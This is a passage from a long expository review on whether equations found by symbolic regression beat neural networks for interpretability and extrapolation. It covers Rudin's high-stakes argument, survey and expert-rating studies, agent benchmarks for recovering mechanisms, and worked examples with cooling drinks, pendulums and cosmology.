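A scientist can print an equation in a paper, and a reader can type it into any programming language. Bartlett and colleagues add that it can run on very limited hardware, such as the small computers inside machines. An equation can also replace a slow calculation. At the Royal Society meeting, Steven Abel of Durham University described formulas that calculate measurable quantities directly from the basic parameters of one proposed extension of particle physics, which normally takes a long chain of difficult computations. Others can also easily retune an equation that has few free parameters. For example, two accurate measurements at different frequencies are enough to fix $a$ and $b$ in Planck's formula.

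Most of these arguments for equations are about convenience, and neural networks have become convenient too. Researchers can share a network as a file, run it in a fraction of a second and retrain it on new data. It can also replace a slow simulation, as an equation can.

Reproducing a network is harder than running it. Malone noted in *AI's black box problem* (*Physics World*, July 2026) that reproduction may require the data, the code, the network's design, the training conditions and the computing environment, even in particle physics, where researchers often share their tools openly. Symbolic regression can also be hard to reproduce, since genetic programming makes random choices and two runs can return different equations. But a printed equation is a complete record of the model, and someone can use or criticise it without repeating the search. That seems to be an advantage, though a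 modest one where good software and archives exist.

### Finding mistakes when the stakes are high

The best-known argument against black-box models concerns decisions in medicine and criminal justice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any model may contain serious errors, because its data may, and that people can find these errors more easily in a model they can read. A post-hoc explanation is no substitute. If it always matched the black-box model, it would itself be an interpretable model, and the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin concludes that people should use a model that is interpretable from the start when mistakes could do serious harm.

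Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The calculation needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules that a defendant could check by hand was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

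COMPAS also shows how an explanation can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could reproduce the scores fairly well while using different inputs from COMPAS.

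Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. So part of the case for interpretable models is really an argument for disclosure. Another of Rudin's examples is a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of machine. An interpretable model would have exposed this, but Rudin says that even a post-hoc explanation would have done so, and thus concedes that explanations catch some errors.

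Interpretable models also take more work to build. Someone who knows the field has to decide what would count as readable there, and finding the best short model is a hard computing problem. Rudin answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a hospital or a court. This argument is persuasive for those settings, but less so for a model that sorts telescope images, where a mistake may waste an afternoon.

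Rudin's conclusion also does not clearly extend to every output of symbolic regression. The models Rudin recommends are short lists of rules and scores that add up whole-number points, built from inputs people already understand. Symbolic regression can produce an equation with one cosine nested inside another, which would not help a doctor find a mistake.

### When accuracy is all that matters

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who had developed random forests, described two cultures in statistics. Statisticians in the first assume a form for the process that produced the data and interpret the fitted parameters. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too heavily on the first approach. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook for actuaries, credits Breiman and Shmueli with the view that data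 analysis has two goals, explanation and prediction.

Shmueli argues that explanation and prediction call for different models, and uses online auctions as an example. Economists who wanted to know what raises the final price studied 461 coin auctions on eBay with an ordinary regression. They left out the number of bids because it results from the bidders' choices. Someone who only wants to forecast the price halfway through an auction should use the number of bids so far, and has no reason to avoid a neural network. Kahlmeyer and colleagues make a similar concession for engineering, where the aim is often reliable prediction within a known range and a readable formula may not be useful.

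Shmueli also shows that a true model can predict worse than a false one. The expected squared error on a new observation is

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and variance from having to estimate its parameters from limited data. Suppose that the truth is $y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Leaving out $x_2$ adds bias but saves the cost of estimating $\beta_2$. On average over the inputs in the data, the false model predicts better if

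$$\sigma^2 > \beta_2^2\,S,$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squares of the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ cannot predict. If there are 25 observations, the noise variance is 1 and that part of $x_2$ has an average square of 0.5, then $S$ is 12.5. The false model wins whenever $\beta_2$ is smaller than about 0.28 in size. With 2,500 observations the limit drops to about 0.028.

This undermines the inference from "this equation predicts best" to "this equation is true", which a scientist who hopes to learn from a fitted formula may be tempted to make. It does not favour black-box models as such, since the best predictor here is the shorter equation.

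The case for choosing models on accuracy alone is weakest in assuming that a model will stay in the conditions it was built for. Rudin notes that a medical model can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. Interpreting a model can also improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

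Researchers can also use the two kinds of model together. Shmueli suggests using the best available predictor as a benchmark for an explanatory model. If the equation predicts almost as well, there may be little left to discover in those data, but if it predicts much worse, the theory is missing something.

### Understanding a phenomenon with an opaque model

The philosopher Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can understand a phenomenon through a model they do not understand. The main obstacle, in Sullivan's view, is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

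Sullivan's first example is a completely transparent model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves, the board is segregated, although each coin needed only 30% of its neighbours to be like itself. Anyone can follow every step, but the model showed only how segregation could arise. To learn why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that people actually move for such reasons. Limited evidence of that kind came only years later, without any change in how readable the model was.

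Sullivan argues that not knowing how a model works is often harmless. For example, a climate model may need to calculate factorials, but a climate scientist doesn't have to know which method the computer uses. Sullivan extends this to neural networks, arguing that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a network if independent evidence shows that its predictions track real causes or dependencies.

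The first half of the argument seems right, and it applies to symbolic regression. A short formula for melting temperature that includes the fourth root of a catalogue number is readable, but no evidence links that root to anything in the material. The second half is harder to accept. The two ways of calculating a factorial give the same answer, so the hidden detail makes no difference. In a neural network, the hidden detail includes which input features the prediction depends on, and scientists often want to know that. Independent evidence could identify those features, but much of the understanding would then come from that evidence.

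Philosophers are still debating the issue. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, reports that Sullivan's view that link uncertainty is a significant hindrance is common. Sullivan has since qualified this view in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that when a mistake would do more harm, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency within it. This brings Sullivan closer to Rudin, at least for medicine and the courts.

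### Rival formulas, and systems without one

Even a readable formula that fits well can mislead if other formulas fit equally well. Take the falling ball again, with 25 measurements over three seconds, each good to about half a metre. The formula $d = 4.90t^2$ fits them. So does

$$d = 980\,\big(1 - \cos(0.1t)\big),$$

with $t$ in seconds and the angle in radians. The two never differ by more than 0.33 metres in the first three seconds. But a reader of the second formula would conclude that the ball slows down, stops after about 31 seconds at a depth of 1,960 metres, and comes back up. Nothing in the measurements rules this out. A penalty on length would favour the first formula, and here it would be right, but the choice would come from the penalty and not from the data.

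Astronomers face this problem with dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. They fit formulas for how its density changes with distance from the centre of a galaxy or cluster. At the Royal Society meeting, Tariq Yasin of the University of Oxford pointed out that there are endless alternative formulas, each corresponding to different physics, so it is unclear what astronomers learn by testing a favoured few. Yasin proposes searching many formulas and ranking them by description length. This stops astronomers from considering only the formulas they already like, but the ranking still depends on how they measure length.

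Neural networks have the same ambiguity, since many different sets of weights can fit the same data, but people rarely try to interpret the weights as a physical explanation. Anyone who wants to interpret an equation that way should therefore also examine other equations that fit nearly as well, and take new measurements where their predictions differ.

Some relationships may have no short formula, and a counting argument shows that most conceivable ones must have none. With four arithmetic operators, three variables and one fixed constant, there are about 25 trillion expression trees of seventeen nodes. But there are $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, ways to answer yes or no for just 45 cases, so even if every tree gave a different set of answers, some sets would have no tree. Allowing adjustable constants would increase the number of possible formulas, but a short formula has room for only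 a few of them.

The relationships found in nature are not chosen at random, so we cannot infer from the counting argument how many real systems lack a short formula. Bartlett and colleagues accept that highly complex systems with many interacting variables may not have one, and recommend symbolic regression where there is good reason to expect a concise relationship. They are most hopeful about large-scale behaviour that emerges from many small parts. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules whose individual paths nobody could write down, but its pressure follows the gas law closely. A scientist may therefore have to look for a formula that describes the averages rather than the details.

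### What scientists have said recently

Physicists still disagree about how much they need to understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports the view of Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen. He expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. He considers this unacceptable because, in his view, the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he also thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves using AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

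David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that reproducibility matters more than interpretability. Caterina Doglioni of the University of Manchester, who works on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, pointed to the large committees that review particle physicists' results. Both are talking mainly about whether a result can be trusted, which committees and repeated tests can do a lot to establish. These checks would not satisfy Krenn, because physicists could confirm a result many times without knowing why it is true.

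According to Bartlett and colleagues, participants at the Royal Society meeting thought a formula must be interpretable, simple and robust as well as fit the data, although people who attend a meeting on symbolic regression are not a neutral sample. Evgeniya Kabliman of the University of Bremen gave a practical reason for preferring equations. In work on metal alloys, an equation can show how each added element or the processing temperature affects the material, which an engineer can use to decide which alloy to make next.

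Equations may not be the only way for people to learn what a network has learned. Newsroom America also describes work by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, in which chess grandmasters studied ideas from the program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without explanation in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, but it was hard to tell how completely.

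## How interpretability is tested

Researchers tested whether grandmasters had learned from AlphaZero's ideas by having them solve puzzles. Developers of symbolic regression rarely test their readers in this way, and most report only a node count. A few groups have quizzed people about formulas, asked an expert to rate them, compared explanations with a known answer, or checked whether an agent that finds a law can also explain what produces it.

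### Quizzing people about formulas

Virgolin and colleagues ran an online survey based on 1,000 formulas randomly generated from four variables, a few constants, arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered eight questions with four options each and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4. The team recruited people by emailing research groups and departments and by posting on Reddit and Twitter. They received 334 responses, or 2,672 answers.

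Half the questions tested whether people could read a formula. One asked for the approximate value of

$$\frac{5x_1 + 1}{\cos(x_2 - 3.14)}$$

when $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 6.28$. The top is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The other half tested whether people could analyse a formula. These questions asked whether it was bounded, always defined, ever zero or ever negative as one variable moved across an interval. For $5\sqrt{\sin(x - 3.14)}$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, the right answer is that the formula is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative when $x$ is positive. The variables stood for nothing, so the survey could not test whether a formula was meaningful.

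The team multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and treated the product as a percentage. After pooling formulas with the same counts of parts and dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 data points. They fitted

$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of nodes, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations other than arithmetic, and $n_c$ the number of times one of those acts directly on another. Adding a constant to a formula brings two nodes and one operation, and costs 0.9 points. Taking the sine of something that is already a cosine costs 8.6. The falling-ball formula $4.90 \times t \times t$ scores 77, and $\sin(\cos\sqrt{x})$ about 58.

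The equation for readability has a moderate fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.545 on held-out groups. Although the equation is itself very easy to read, it fails badly on formulas much larger than those in the survey. For example, a weighted sum of a hundred measurements has 399 nodes and 199 operations, so the equation gives it a score of −100, even though the quantity being predicted cannot fall below zero.

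Because the team pooled both kinds of question before fitting, the equation cannot show which formulas are easy to calculate but hard to analyse. They also had too few respondents to separate experts from beginners. When they used the score instead of node count to guide a search on 13 data sets, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate for the same trade-off. The team's own judgement is that these formulas are "arguably more interpretable".

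*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) gives evidence that some kinds of complexity matter more than others. Participants used explanations made of logical rules to work out a system's response, verify a suggested response, and decide whether a change in the inputs would make that response wrong. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated variables did, a difference that a count of symbols would not capture.

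*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readability helps people with other tasks, in a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model had two inputs or eight and whether participants could see its workings, but kept its predictions the same.

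People who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at simulating its predictions, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

This result poses a problem for Rudin's argument that people find errors more easily in a model they can read. The participants were not specialists, and they did not have weeks to examine the model, as a physicist might with a new formula. Working out a formula's limits is also a different task from judging one price at a time. But the linear models were simpler than many of the equations symbolic regression produces, and reading them did not help people catch errors. The claim that an equation makes mistakes easier to find needs direct testing.

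### Asking an expert whether to trust a model

The original SRBench, a large test suite for symbolic regression, measured interpretability by the size of an equation on real data and by exact recovery on synthetic data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues say its extension, SRBench++, introduced expert ratings. These came from the 2022 competition, in which de Franca and colleagues tested programs on predicting Covid-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state. The data ran from August 2020 to April 2022 and included vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures. Each model used the previous two weeks of data to predict a count two weeks ahead.

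Each program ran ten times on each task, and the organisers kept the model with the highest $R^2$ on the test data. M. S. Majumder, an infectious-disease expert and one of the paper's authors, then looked at the chosen models one at a time. The screen showed the name of the program, the model's $R^2$ and simplicity score, the equation, and two plots comparing its predictions with the real counts. Majumder rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

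The program uDSR came first with a final score of 5.75, followed by QLattice with 5.21 and GeneticEngine with 4.99. PySR was sixth of eight with 4.17, and E2ET, a pretrained transformer, was last with 2.72. De Franca and colleagues describe uDSR's result as a comparably simple, plausible linear model with a single interaction, a term in which inputs act jointly.

The results do not show whether the expert's ranking matched accuracy or size. The final score is a harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust,

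$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/s + 1/t},$$

and the paper does not list the trust ratings separately. Since $R^2$ cannot exceed 1, a harmonic mean that used it directly would stay below 3. The organisers presumably combined ranks, as they did in the competition's other track. Suppose the best of eight programs gets 8 points on each criterion. A program with 8 for accuracy, 8 for simplicity and 3 for trust would score 5.1, and so would one with 3 for accuracy and 8 for the other two. The expert's opinion of the two programs would be very different.

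Publishing the ratings would only partly solve this, because Majumder saw the accuracy and simplicity scores before answering. That might explain any agreement between the scores and the ratings. The accuracy scores were also too favourable. The organisers had picked each model for its performance on the test data, and the test periods were three-week blocks between five-week blocks of training data. A model could do well by filling gaps in an epidemic it had been trained on, which is easier than forecasting a new wave.

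The question was about trust, and a specialist may trust a model because its terms make sense, because its plots look right, or both. The rating may therefore reflect whether an equation is meaningful, but it does not measure that separately. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that the expert first had to decide what counted as interpretable. They also note that comparing models in pairs would have greatly increased the work. Eight models for each of three tasks would have made 84 pairs. With only one expert, there is no way to know whether another would have agreed.

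*Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics* (Druga, 2026) reports interviews with more scientists, though about a broader question. It introduces AutoSim, in which coding agents write simulation programs, run them and revise them against measurements. These programs are usually longer than equations, but people can read and edit them. The 13 scientists emphasised that trusting a learned program requires checking that it is physically plausible as well as accurate, tracking changes between versions, and testing it on independent data.

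Readable code makes it easier to check plausibility and track changes. For example, a reader can look for a term that creates energy from nothing, or compare two versions of a program and see that an agent has added friction.

These were formative interviews, used to learn what a system should offer. They record what scientists consider necessary, but do not test whether reading a program helps them judge it correctly. Druga also describes a manual audit that identified the physical terms and numerical methods in three AutoSim programs. The audit is direct evidence that someone could find meaning in the code, but it covered only those three programs and included no planted errors to show what an auditor would miss.

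### Comparing explanations with the true formula

Researchers can test explanations without human readers if they already know the right explanation. Aldeia and de França (2022), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, built a benchmark for such tests from 100 physics equations. They fitted symbolic regression and other models, both transparent and opaque, to data from each equation. They then applied several methods that estimate how strongly each input affects a prediction.

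An explanation can be checked against a known formula, such as the one for kinetic energy, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. The energy changes at a rate of $mv$ with respect to speed and $v^2/2$ with respect to mass. For a mass of 2 kilograms moving at 3 metres per second, those rates are 6 and 4.5. An explanation of a fitted model should come close to these values if both the model and the explanation method are good.

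Aldeia and de França concluded that symbolic regression could return accurate models with appropriate explanations. The most robust explanation methods were partial effects, which are rates of change like those above, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input variables according to their average contributions. Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path between two sets of input values, was unstable on models made of decision trees. This is unsurprising because the output of such models changes in steps and has a slope of zero between them.

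The benchmark measures one part of analysability, whether the model responds to changes in its inputs as the real system does. Accurate predictions do not guarantee this. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a correct formula changes its predictions by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. The benchmark does not measure whether a person could have derived the behaviour from the equation, because a computer calculates all the explanations. It also needs a known formula to compare the explanations with, which a scientist studying a new system does not have.

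### From the law to the mechanism

A formula can be correct even if nobody knows what its parts represent. Suppose the liver and kidneys both remove a drug from the blood, so that its concentration falls as $e^{-(k_1 + k_2)t}$. Blood measurements give only the sum $k_1 + k_2$, so a symbolic regression program may recover the law perfectly without showing how much of the drug each organ removes, or even that two organs are involved.

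MechBench, a benchmark by Zihan Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, scores AI agents separately on the law and the mechanism. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report about the work, compares the two tasks to Kepler's description of how planets move and Newton's explanation of why. The researchers took 16 families of known mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science and altered the mechanisms in scientifically sensible ways, so that agents could not just recall textbook answers. This produced 512 problems, and a core set of 80 for closer analysis.

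An agent sees observations and some scientific background, and must return both the law and the hidden mechanism. The researchers grade the mechanism by checking whether it correctly predicts internal quantities that the law alone does not determine. In the drug example, such a quantity might be the rate of removal by the kidneys. They also looked for equally plausible mechanisms that would produce the same observations, and excluded problems where they found one.

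机器之心 gives percentages for the core set, which correspond to these numbers of problems out of 80:

| Agent | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Right law, wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 (35.00%) | 11 (13.75%) | 18 of 28 |
| The same, with the correct law supplied | not applicable | 36 (45.00%) | 44 of 80 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 58 (72.50%) | 38 (47.50%) | 25 of 58 |

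GPT-6 Astra recovered more than three times as many mechanisms as GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, but still missed the mechanism in 43% of the cases where it had the right law. On problems with five alterations, it recovered half the laws but only 12.5% of the mechanisms.

Supplying the law also raised the number of mechanisms the older model found from 11 to 36. This is good evidence that a correct equation helps an agent look for the cause, and it fits the argument that equations are useful for building theory. Yet even with the equation, the agent still missed more than half the mechanisms. The numbers also imply that GPT-6 Astra found the right mechanism for five problems without finding the right law, perhaps because it identified the parts correctly but made a mistake in combining them.

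Of the tests so far, MechBench comes closest to measuring whether an equation is meaningful, but it measures this only for the agent that proposes the equation. A human specialist might do better or worse with the same law. Fair grading required excluding ambiguous problems, but scientists face such problems all the time. *Position*, a 2026 paper that urges researchers to put identifying structure ahead of building complex models, argues that many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data. If so, good predictions and a coherent explanation from a language model are both weak evidence for any one mechanism.

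*SysBio-SR* (2026) tests symbolic regression on 198 biological systems from the scientific literature, each described by equations for how quantities change over time. It scores how closely a recovered model reproduces the changes and, for three methods, whether the model contains the right reactions. High accuracy did not guarantee the right reactions. One method, KineSelect, beat strong rivals such as SISR both at identifying reactions and at predicting outside the training conditions, but its expressions were more complex, so ranking by simplicity would have put a less informative model first. Each system had only one training run, which may not have been enough to tell competing mechanisms apart.

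Another way to test a proposed mechanism is to see what a reader can predict from it. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) does this with a language model as the reader. An agent studies observations and writes a hypothesis about what produced them. The reader then uses the hypothesis to predict whether a response will rise, fall or stay the same under conditions the agent did not see. The 300 tasks, 180 of them hard, are based on mechanisms from papers in 14 fields.

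On the hard tasks, the reader was right 83% of the time when given a description of the true mechanism in words, and 97.5% when the description included numerical parameters. With a mechanism from a different task, it was right 40% of the time, not much better than guessing among three answers. With hypotheses from the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, it was right 51% of the time. Several other agents scored around 30%, partly because the researchers scored missing answers as if the agent had written nothing, which gives a score of about 17%.

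The gain from 83% to 97.5% suggests that readers learn more from a quantitative statement than from a verbal description, at least when the reader is a language model that can do the calculations. In another test on 40 tasks, giving agents ready-made summaries of the patterns in the data raised their scores by ten percentage points, so part of their difficulty was in noticing the evidence.

*EurekaBench* (2026) found a similar gap between prediction and explanation. It gives agents long research tasks, such as finding a law for the flow of an ice shelf, and scores whether they respect known scientific constraints, how accurately their mechanisms predict, and what scientific insight they provide. Agents often concentrated on predictive accuracy, where they could match or surpass human scientists, but fell well short of the human reference on insight.

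### Experiments nobody seems to have run

None of these studies tests the main practical claim for equations. A direct test would give scientists either an equation or a black-box model, equally accurate and with the same planted error, and count how many found the error. The apartment experiments came close, but used linear models and members of the public. Repeating them with specialists would be expensive. If 60% found the error with the black-box model and 75% with the equation, a study would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

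Nobody seems to have checked whether node counts predict how interpretable specialists find equations from their own field. Virgolin and colleagues had many respondents, but the formulas they showed them weren't about any particular subject. The SRBench++ equations did come from a real subject, but only one expert judged them. A future competition could fill much of this gap with little extra effort by asking several experts to rate each equation before they see its accuracy, and publishing every rating.

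It is harder to measure whether equations lead to better theories. Planck's formula did, but there is no comparison group of physicists who worked from a black-box model instead. MechBench's experiments with supplied laws offer a partial substitute. They compared agents that were given the law with agents that had to find it. Researchers could also give some agents the correct equation and others a black-box model that makes the same predictions, then compare how many mechanisms each group recovers.

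## Why a short equation might predict beyond its data

The other reason to prefer equations is that they may predict better beyond the data they were fitted to. This is usually called "generalisation", a word that covers at least four different things.

### Four kinds of generalisation

Take a hot drink that starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C. Suppose that its temperature after $t$ minutes follows Newton's law of cooling exactly:

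$$T = 20 + 70\,e^{-0.05t}.$$

Suppose someone measures the temperature of a drink in a cup from 0 to 35 minutes and fits a model to the data. In-domain prediction covers times up to 35 minutes, and out-of-domain prediction covers later times, such as 120 minutes. Transfer means using the model on a new source of data, such as another cup in another room, either unchanged or after refitting its constants to a few new measurements. Recovery means finding an equation mathematically equivalent to the law that produced the data.

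Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. A quadratic curve can stay within 1.5°C of the drink's temperature for the first 35 minutes and be wrong by more than 250°C at 120 minutes. A formula with the right constants for this cup correctly predicts the temperature at 120 minutes, but in a cellar at 5°C the same formula's prediction is 15°C too high. A formula can also transfer widely without being the exact law. The school formula for the period of a pendulum, $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, works for long and short pendulums, on the Earth and on the Moon, as long as the swings are small. The exact period also depends on the size of the swing, and is 18% longer than the formula gives when the pendulum swings out to 90° on each side.

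Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that programs that look for scientific laws should be tested mainly on whether they recover the law's form, because it is hard to choose out-of-domain data that will distinguish rival formulas. But a formula with the right form can still predict badly if its fitted constants are wrong or the conditions change.

### How each kind of model continues the curve

The models below all follow the drink's temperature fairly closely for 35 minutes. At 120 minutes the true temperature is 20.2°C.

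| Model | Prediction at 120 minutes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic through the temperatures at 0, 17.5 and 35 minutes | 288°C | +268°C |
| Straight continuation from 35 minutes, typical of a ReLU network | −19.5°C | −40°C |
| Random forest | about 32°C | +12°C |
| Short formula $1840/(t + 20)$ | 13.1°C | −7°C |

The quadratic, $90 - 3.013t + 0.03886t^2$, reaches its lowest point at 39 minutes and then climbs because the squared term outweighs the linear one. It has three free parameters, the same number as the true law, so having too many parameters does not explain its error. Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran a similar experiment, also with 35 minutes of data, and chose the polynomial using a criterion that penalises each parameter. Their polynomial erred in the other direction, falling below room temperature, while an equation found by PySR extrapolated better.

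Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input, the network's output is a chain of straight segments, and the last one continues straight beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach straight lines along any direction away from the origin. In experiments, straight lines fitted the networks' predictions with an $R^2$ above 0.99 almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. At 35 minutes the drink is cooling by 0.61°C a minute, and a straight line with that slope would pass room temperature at 55 minutes and freezing point at 88.

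Networks made of other units behave differently beyond their training data. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks of tanh units, which are S-shaped, tend towards a constant. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. One made of S-shaped units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. One made of GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, kept growing in nearly straight lines and returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the correct value is 40,000. However, Rocha and colleagues cite evidence that networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant as their inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the single value that best fits the training data.

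A random forest averages temperatures from its training data, so it cannot predict anything below the lowest one, 32.2°C. All times after 35 minutes fall on the same side of every yes-or-no test in its trees, so the forest predicts the same temperature for all of them. Boosted trees also give a constant prediction after 35 minutes, for the same reason.

The short formula is the closest of the four at 120 minutes. Its error never exceeds 2°C in the first 35 minutes, and it has only five nodes, compared with eight in the true law. But it predicts that the drink will cool towards 0°C whatever the room temperature, and after about three and a half hours the random forest is more accurate. Anyone who knows the room is at 20°C can find this fault by checking what the formula predicts as $t$ grows.

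### What the argument for equations assumes

The case for expecting equations to extrapolate is that a law of nature is the same law outside the measured range. An equation that states the law should therefore work there too, while a flexible curve has no reason to. Bartlett and colleagues put this cautiously. They say that an equation may extrapolate more reliably if it captures at least an approximation of the true physics, and can fail dramatically if it does not. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

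1. The system obeys a compact law in the variables and operators that the search may use.
2. The search finds that law and not a look-alike.
3. The law still holds in the new range.
4. The data determine the law's constants closely enough.

The pendulum is a counterexample to the first. Its exact period is an integral that no finite combination of arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions can express. A search with those operators can find a good approximation, such as the small-swing period multiplied by $1 + \theta^2/16$, where $\theta$ is the largest angle in radians. This approximation is accurate to within 0.5% for swings of up to 60°. At 170° it gives a factor of 1.55, but the true factor is 2.44, because a pendulum that nearly reaches the top moves very slowly there.

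The drink's short formula has already shown how a search can settle on a look-alike, and Desmond reports a real case from cosmology. The accepted law for the expansion rate $H$ of the universe, as a function of redshift $z$ (how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object), is

$$H^2 = H_0^2\left(\Omega_\Lambda + \Omega_m(1+z)^3\right),$$

where $H_0$ is today's rate and $\Omega_\Lambda$ and $\Omega_m$ are the shares of dark energy and matter. An exhaustive search on 1,590 supernovae, ranked by description length, preferred $H^2 = \theta_0(1+z)^{1+z}$ by odds of 136 to 1. With matter at 30%, the accepted law puts $H^2$ at 1.71 times today's value when $z$ is 0.5, and the rival formula puts it at 1.84. When $z$ is 9, the accepted law gives about 300 and the rival gives ten billion. Desmond does not conclude that the accepted law is wrong, only that these data cannot settle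 the matter.

Nobody knows the true law of the universe for certain, but Desmond's work on galaxies includes a test on artificial data, for which the correct formula is known. The search was for a formula that gives the actual acceleration of stars and gas from the acceleration that visible matter alone would cause. According to one theory, when both are very small, the actual acceleration becomes proportional to the square root of the acceleration from visible matter. On the real data, most of the best formulas levelled off to a constant instead. The same thing happened on artificial data generated from a formula with the square-root behaviour. The search got the extrapolation wrong there because the data covered a limited range and were noisy.

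The cooling law stops holding when the drink starts to freeze. In a freezer at −18°C, with the same cooling rate, the drink's temperature is $-18 + 108e^{-0.05t}$ until it reaches 0°C at about 36 minutes. The formula gives −9°C at 50 minutes, but a drink that is mostly water would stay near 0°C for roughly an hour and a half while it froze. No measurement from the first half hour, however precise, could reveal this, so the third premise always depends on knowledge from outside the data.

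An equation with the right form can still predict badly if its constants are wrong. If the measurements of the original drink stop after five minutes, $90e^{-0.0383t}$ fits them almost as well as the true equation does. It has the form of Newton's law with a room at 0°C, and the two curves never differ by more than 0.2°C in those five minutes, but at 120 minutes it predicts 0.9°C. Measuring for 35 minutes largely removes the problem. With a reading every minute and a typical measurement error of 0.5°C, an equation of the right form fitted to those readings is typically off by about 0.75°C at 120 minutes.

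### What fewer parameters and shorter descriptions buy

Short equations also have a statistical advantage, and it does not require the equation to be a law of nature. Each free parameter lets a model bend a little towards the noise. For a weighted sum of $p$ terms that has the right form, fitted to $N$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on new measurements at the same inputs is

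$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{N}\right).$$

With 36 readings, three parameters add 8% to the squared error and 20 parameters add 56%.

In symbolic regression, counting parameters is not enough, because the program also chooses the form, and among hundreds of thousands of candidates a few will fit the noise by luck. Description length charges for that choice as well. The version that Desmond uses is

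$$L(D) = -\ln \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) + k\ln n - \frac{p}{2}\ln 3 + \sum_j \ln c_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\tfrac12 \ln I_{ii} + \ln|\hat\theta_i|\right).$$

The first term is the length needed to encode the errors, where $\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)$ is the probability of the data under the equation with its best-fitting constants. The second is the length needed to state a tree of $k$ nodes with $n$ distinct symbols, and the $c_j$ are any whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies the formula. The remaining terms are the length needed to state the $p$ fitted constants $\hat\theta_i$. The quantity $I_{ii}$ measures how sharply the fit worsens when one constant changes, so a constant that needs many digits adds more to the total. The total is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

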